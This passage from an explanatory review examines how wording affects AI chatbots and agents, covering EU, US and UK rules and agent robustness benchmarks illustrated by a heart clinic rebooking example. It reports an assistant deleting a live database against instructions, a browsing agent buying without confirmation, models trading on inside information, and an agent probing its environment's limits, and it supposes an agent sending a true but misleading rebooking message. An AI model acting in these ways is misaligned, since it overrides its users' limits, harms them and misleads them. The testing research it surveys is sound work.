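None of the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as triage of emergency patients, now have until 2 December 2027. AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists medical devices among those products. A general chatbot that its maker does not intend for either purpose may fall outside both groups, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

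Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt from the requirements until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A new underlying model can change how a chatbot responds to wording, so it matters a lot whether switching models counts as a significant change.

Companies have had to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system since 2 August 2026. Developers and organisations that deploy AI must also already support AI literacy among their staff, but this duty does not cover a patient at home.

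The delay has not satisfied critics who consider the Act too strict. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the changes were largely cosmetic and mainly gave the EU more time. Her complaint is compatible with that of Tamponi and colleagues, because a vague duty can be expensive to meet without protecting anyone.

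The requirements for medical devices may change again before 2028. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit Article 15 and several other articles where product law protects people equally well, and gives it until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements for medical devices that use AI and asked the Commission for tailored rules, according to *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report on caleaeuropeana.ro. The committee also wants to allow some product updates without a full new assessment. This is a negotiating position, not yet law. If it passes, how the rules treat model updates will matter a great deal for prompt sensitivity, because test results from the old model may not hold for the new one.

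### The United States and the United Kingdom

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. A hospital can use it to decide who tests a chatbot and what happens after a failure, but the framework sets no pass mark for robustness. Tamponi and colleagues note that NIST also runs a programme that develops ways to measure the performance and robustness of AI, including language systems.

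US law on medical software depends heavily on a product's intended users and purpose. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it serves health professionals and lets them review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients. A company's stated purpose therefore matters, and OpenAI has stressed that ChatGPT is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. The exemption relies on professionals being able to check the reasoning, but a doctor who reviews one convincing reply cannot tell that a different description of the same patient would have produced different advice.

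The United Kingdom relies mainly on guidance, codes of practice and supervised trials, according to the July issue of Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies try out AI medical products under its supervision, and recently reported on the second phase. In July 2026 the MHRA published guidance on when software that listens to consultations counts as a medical device, and updated its guidance on digital mental health tools. The *Digest*'s August issue reports that the Airlock's latest results point to difficulties in deciding whether a product is a medical device, defining its purpose, and managing it as it changes after launch.

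## Extending the tests to agents that act

Li and colleagues propose extending their method to agents and longer conversations but have not tested it on either, so the evidence must come from other research.

### How one request becomes many steps

The model inside an agent receives the user's request and a list of tools, such as one that searches a calendar and one that cancels a booking. It writes a tool call, which names a tool and specifies its inputs. Software carries out the call and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes the next call. This continues until the model indicates that the task is finished.

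Suppose a heart clinic uses an agent to manage its bookings. One patient writes, "Please move my Tuesday appointment to Thursday or Friday afternoon this week. If both are full, keep Tuesday." Another makes the same request by writing, "hi can we swap my tues appt for thurs or fri afternoon this wk? if theyre full just leave it". The agent finds and books a new slot for the first patient before cancelling the Tuesday appointment, but for the second patient it cancels Tuesday before it searches for a new slot.

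If Thursday has a free slot, both patients end up with the same appointment. If both afternoons are full, the second patient has lost her Tuesday slot, and someone else may take it before the agent can restore it. The agent also faces a different problem now, because the calendar shows a heart patient with no appointment. It might book the next free slot, six weeks away, and tell her that it has rescheduled her appointment. The message would be true, but she could not tell from it that the agent cancelled her Tuesday slot before looking for another.

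*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two incidents in which agents caused harm after ordinary requests. An assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The researchers argue that rewording tests would have shown whether Replit's assistant followed the ban on deletion under other phrasings. They made that judgement in hindsight, and neither incident is evidence that wording was the cause.

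### Small diversions add up

If wording diverts each step of a task with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one diversion in *n* steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a 2% chance per step, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 10% in a 5-step task, 33% in a 20-step task (1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>), and 87% in a 100-step task.

The 2% is invented, and real agents may do better because they can recover. The 33% falls to about 18% if an agent corrects half of its diversions before they matter, and to 4% if it corrects nine in ten. Some diversions are also harmless, such as checking Friday before Thursday.

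Real agents may also do worse, because errors are linked. If diversions are independent, a 20-step run contains an average of 0.4 diverted steps. If every step after the first diversion also goes off course, the average rises to 3.7, although the chance of at least one diversion is still 33%. Links can also reduce the risk. If the agent interprets the request once at the start and never reconsiders, the whole run may depend on a single 2% chance. The formula therefore cannot replace running whole tasks.

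Evidence on how well agents recover from tool errors is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues made 20% of tool calls fail, for example with a timeout, and most models did nearly as well as before. But this was a mild test if the software followed their published pseudocode, which retries a failed call up to three times, so that an agent would see an error in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) returned an error after the first tool call in every run, and accuracy fell by roughly 30%. Most of the 21 models they tested were small open ones, so larger models might recover more often.

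An agent can recover less easily from a misread request than from a timeout, because a misreading produces no error message. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) looked for the point where runs diverge. They made two kinds of changes to 1,530 maths and general-knowledge questions. One kind reworded the question, and the other changed its layout or order or added an irrelevant sentence. Across ten models, rewording changed the final answer about 20 percentage points more often than the other changes did. Random variation affects both kinds of change, so it should account for little of that difference.

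In 1,800 runs of an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B, rewording tended to leave the first action unchanged. From the second step on, however, the model's written reasoning drifted further from the original than it did after layout changes, and the model corrected itself only about 2% of the time. A tester who checked only the first action would miss this drift.

But the drift often did not matter. On the tasks where the researchers expected the gap, rewording changed this model's answers only about one point more often than layout changes did. The larger gap for the other models is uncertain, because a very small model wrote the paraphrases and a second model judge agreed only moderately with the first. The tasks involved reasoning to an answer, so the results are weak evidence about agents that change bookings or files.

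### Context: working tools and a user who reveals facts gradually

To meet the context criterion, a test must give the agent a realistic task and working tools. In the clinic example, a booking must fill a slot in the test calendar, and a cancelled slot must become available to others. Similarly, in τ-bench, a widely used customer service benchmark, the agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up and change records in a database. Designers can easily make mistakes when writing such tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

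The user should also reveal information gradually, as people do. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction was a puzzle about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. The simulated user first asked how long it would be before he was ready, and later mentioned how many he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

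The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with ten conversations for each instruction and condition. In one condition the model received the original instruction, in another all the pieces at once as a list, and in the third at most one piece per turn. The list is a control for rewording, since it uses the new wording but withholds nothing. These are the scores on the task closest to an agent's work, writing the correct tool calls:

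| Model | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 98.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.1% | 97.1% | 65.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4% | 96.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |

The new wording did not reduce performance here, but delivering the instruction gradually reduced it substantially. Across all six tasks, performance fell by an average of 39% when the pieces came one at a time, but stayed at about 95% of its original level when they came together in a list. Splitting an instruction over just two turns also lowered performance in the two models tested that way.

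Laban and Hayashi also measured ability and reliability separately. They took a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction as its best case, and the gap between that score and its 10th-percentile score as its unreliability. The best case fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. So the models could often still do the task on a good run, but on a bad run they tended to guess the missing facts, offer a full solution too early and then stick to it.

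Repeating all the facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, well below the 93.0% it scored when it received them all at once. Such a recap may come too late for an agent that has already acted on incomplete information, for example by cancelling a Tuesday appointment the user wanted to keep and losing the slot.

In a reply, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to a lack of ability. They report that closing this gap significantly reduces the drop. The 2025 figures come from models that their makers have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how large the problem is today.

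The users in these tests are also language models, and simulated patients were a poor guide to real people in the Oxford-led experiment. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start, varied less and objected less often when something went wrong than the people did. These differences can change how often the agent succeeds. The simulators also often rated the agent more favourably. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which used GPT-4o as the agent, found that results depended on which model played the user and that the simulations had demographic biases.

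If a user simulator states every condition in its first message, it removes much of the variation that a test of wording is meant to study, so testers should repeat part of the test with people.

### Utility: the final state and what happened on the way

For an agent, the reference standard should describe the state of the world at the end of the task. τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent gets credit for correctly changing a flight regardless of what it wrote to the customer or which steps it took.

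Scoring that accepts only one exact action can make agents look far more sensitive to wording than they are. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) reworded 200 requests to nine models, whose scores fell by 8–19%. One rewording changed "Miami,Florida" to "Miami,FL". The models passed "Miami, FL" to the weather tool, and the scorer marked it wrong because its list of accepted answers did not include that form.

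Between 70% and 90% of the errors were mismatched values of this general kind, and the researchers attribute most of the failures to the scoring. Llama 3.1-70B's score fell from 96.5% to 82.5%, but it would return to 96.5% if four-fifths of its errors were actually correct answers marked wrong.

Checking only the final state can miss a risky order of actions. An agent that cancels the Tuesday appointment before searching for another still reaches the right final state if Thursday has a free slot. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but varied the order more. The order often makes no difference, but here cancelling first could leave the patient without an appointment if no other slot is free.

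One answer is to require every step to be valid, as one measure in *AgentNoiseBench* does (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). That could penalise harmless detours if the judge of each step is too strict. A tester can instead list the actions that no route may include, such as cancelling before a replacement exists, opening another patient's record or messaging someone without permission.

Because some violations are much worse than others, Rabanser and colleagues have a model judge check each run against a list of rules and rate the severity of its worst violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Their risk score is the share of runs with a violation multiplied by the average severity in those runs. The score is 0.04 if 10% of runs have violations with an average severity of 0.4, but also if 4% have violations with a severity of 1, so a tester should report the share and the average severity as well. The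 researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. In their airline tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models.

Wording can also affect cost, so two users could get equally good code but pay very different amounts. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested an instruction to consider several approaches. A concise version of the instruction tripled the amount of reasoning, and a wordy version multiplied it by 6.7. Control instructions of matching length left it almost unchanged, so the extra words alone do not explain the increase.

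### Elicitation: goals, order, corrections and unstated limits

Testers can reword an agent's task as they would a question to a chatbot, but several other kinds of variation matter more once the AI acts. One patient may name the action she wants ("move my appointment"), while another gives only the goal ("I need to be seen later this week"). The condition about keeping Tuesday may come first, last, or in a second message after the agent has begun. People also correct themselves ("Sorry, I meant next week").

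Unstated limits are the hardest to test. A patient may not mention that she can travel only when hospital transport is available, because she assumes the clinic knows. If the transport booking is in her record, the agent should find it. Otherwise, the agent can't learn of the limit without asking, so a fair test checks whether it asks before doing something it can't undo. A tester therefore has to decide in advance which limits the agent could have discovered.

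*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that studies of agents' robustness have mostly varied things like prompt templates and tool interfaces rather than the user's instructions.

Rabanser and colleagues did vary the instructions. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. On the airline tasks, most leading models did almost as well with the paraphrases as with the original wording. On GAIA, 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files, several models did markedly worse with the paraphrases.

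The researchers suggest that the airline's small set of tools limits the damage a misreading can do. On the open web, a slightly different reading can lead to a different search, and each later step builds on what that search finds. This explanation is plausible, but the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, and the study did not test the effect of the tools separately.

The paraphrases do not always preserve the task. In one example, the paraphrase names Paris in a question about its population, although the agent had to work out which city was meant in the original. In another, from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results, "3 checked bags" becomes three bags "with me", which could mean hand luggage and a different fee.

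Their measure of robustness to wording is the accuracy with paraphrases divided by the accuracy with the original, capped at 1. Like any comparison of average accuracy, this misses flips that cancel out. But they also ran every original task five times, so it is possible to recover a rerun baseline. If *C* is their score for consistent outcomes, the share of pairs of runs that disagree is

$$\frac{5}{4}\cdot\frac{1-C}{2}$$

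A score of 0.7 would mean about 19% of pairs disagree without any rewording. Some variation remained even at a temperature of zero, which rounding and changes in server load can cause.

Other tests suggest that simple rewording is a smaller problem than faulty information about tools. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark of 199 single-request tasks, typing errors and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5%, while misleading information about the tools lowered it by about 40%. Each change was based on a documented failure. In one, a program crashed because the agent had copied a user's typing error into the name of a tool. Early mistakes have little chance to spread within a single request, so the 5% figure may understate the effect on longer tasks.

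AgentNoiseBench reports larger effects. GPT-5.2's success rate on a newer version of τ-bench fell from 81% to 72% when users' messages were noisy, and to 61% when the tools were noisy. The types of noise came from real logs, but the researchers tuned their noise generator to lower another strong model's performance as much as possible while leaving the task solvable. Some simulated users also contradicted themselves or deliberately tested the agent's limits. The nine-point drop from noisy messages is therefore closer to a worst-case result than to what ordinary users would experience.

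*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) also found that altered tool outputs did the most damage. The benchmark records the first stage at which a tool call fails. An agent that picks the wrong tool will usually fill in the wrong settings too, so a tester who counted only the last error would blame the wrong skill. The same record could help a tester tell whether the clinic's agent misread the request or the calendar.

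### A test of the rebooking agent

For the clinic, a tester could run the two patients' messages against two versions of the calendar. The standard is the same for both messages:

| | Thursday has a free slot | Both afternoons are full |
|---|---|---|
| Right final state | One appointment, on Thursday afternoon | The original Tuesday appointment |
| Acceptable differences in route | Checking either day first, or asking the patient to confirm | Checking either day first, or offering a later date without booking it |
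| Failures | Two bookings, or none | Tuesday cancelled, even if the agent later restores it |
| Near miss | Tuesday cancelled before the agent books Thursday | None |
| Forbidden in both | Opening another patient's record | Moving another patient's appointment |

The full calendar matters most because it is the only one where cancelling first does visible harm. A tester who used only the calendar with a free slot might conclude that wording made no difference.

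The test also needs changes to the patient's message that should alter what the agent does. If the patient writes "only Friday", the agent must not book Thursday. If she adds that her chest has felt tight since this morning, the agent should give her urgent advice and alert staff instead of just moving the appointment.

Running each of the four combinations 20 times takes 80 runs. Suppose the agent loses the Tuesday slot in one of 20 runs with the formal message and in five of 20 with the casual one. Even if wording had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. With 100 runs each and the same rates, it would very rarely arise by chance.

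Testing for rare harms takes even more runs. If an agent never loses the slot in 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure for each wording the clinic wants to vouch for. Until it has that evidence, the clinic could have the agent ask the patient before any cancellation. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent with nobody checking its work should meet a higher standard than one whose user approves each result.

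### When wording affects whether an agent breaks a rule

A small experiment described in an online forum post tested how wording affects whether models take harmful actions. Seven models played a trading agent at a struggling company and received a tip based on inside information. The experimenters wrote 36 variations of the scenario, changing names, formatting or sentences, and ran each 300 times at a temperature of 0.7.

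GPT-5, the open model GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused to trade on the tip. The other four models, from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, behaved very differently from one version to another. Three of them never traded illegally in at least one version but did so in 70% to 88% of runs in their worst version. Changing only the company's name raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of illegal trading from 43% to 88%. With 300 runs per version, sampling error is at most about six points either way, so chance cannot explain that gap.

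This is one artificial scenario, built to tempt the model, and the ranges compare the most extreme of many versions. Some rewrites also changed the facts. In one, a merger announcement with no stated time became an acquisition announcement due tomorrow, which makes the tip more valuable. Changes to the company names are better evidence, since the names should not matter. The result is a good reason to test an agent's rules in several wordings, but it does not measure how often ordinary requests lead agents to break them.

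*Read and Ignore* (2026) includes a similar check on agents that choose their own activities in simulated public services. In a pilot of 80 runs with two models, the agents' main behaviour stayed the same under every rewording. But one model's attempts to probe the limits of its environment fell from about three turns per run under one wording to almost none under another. A developer who tested only the second wording would have seen little sign of this probing.
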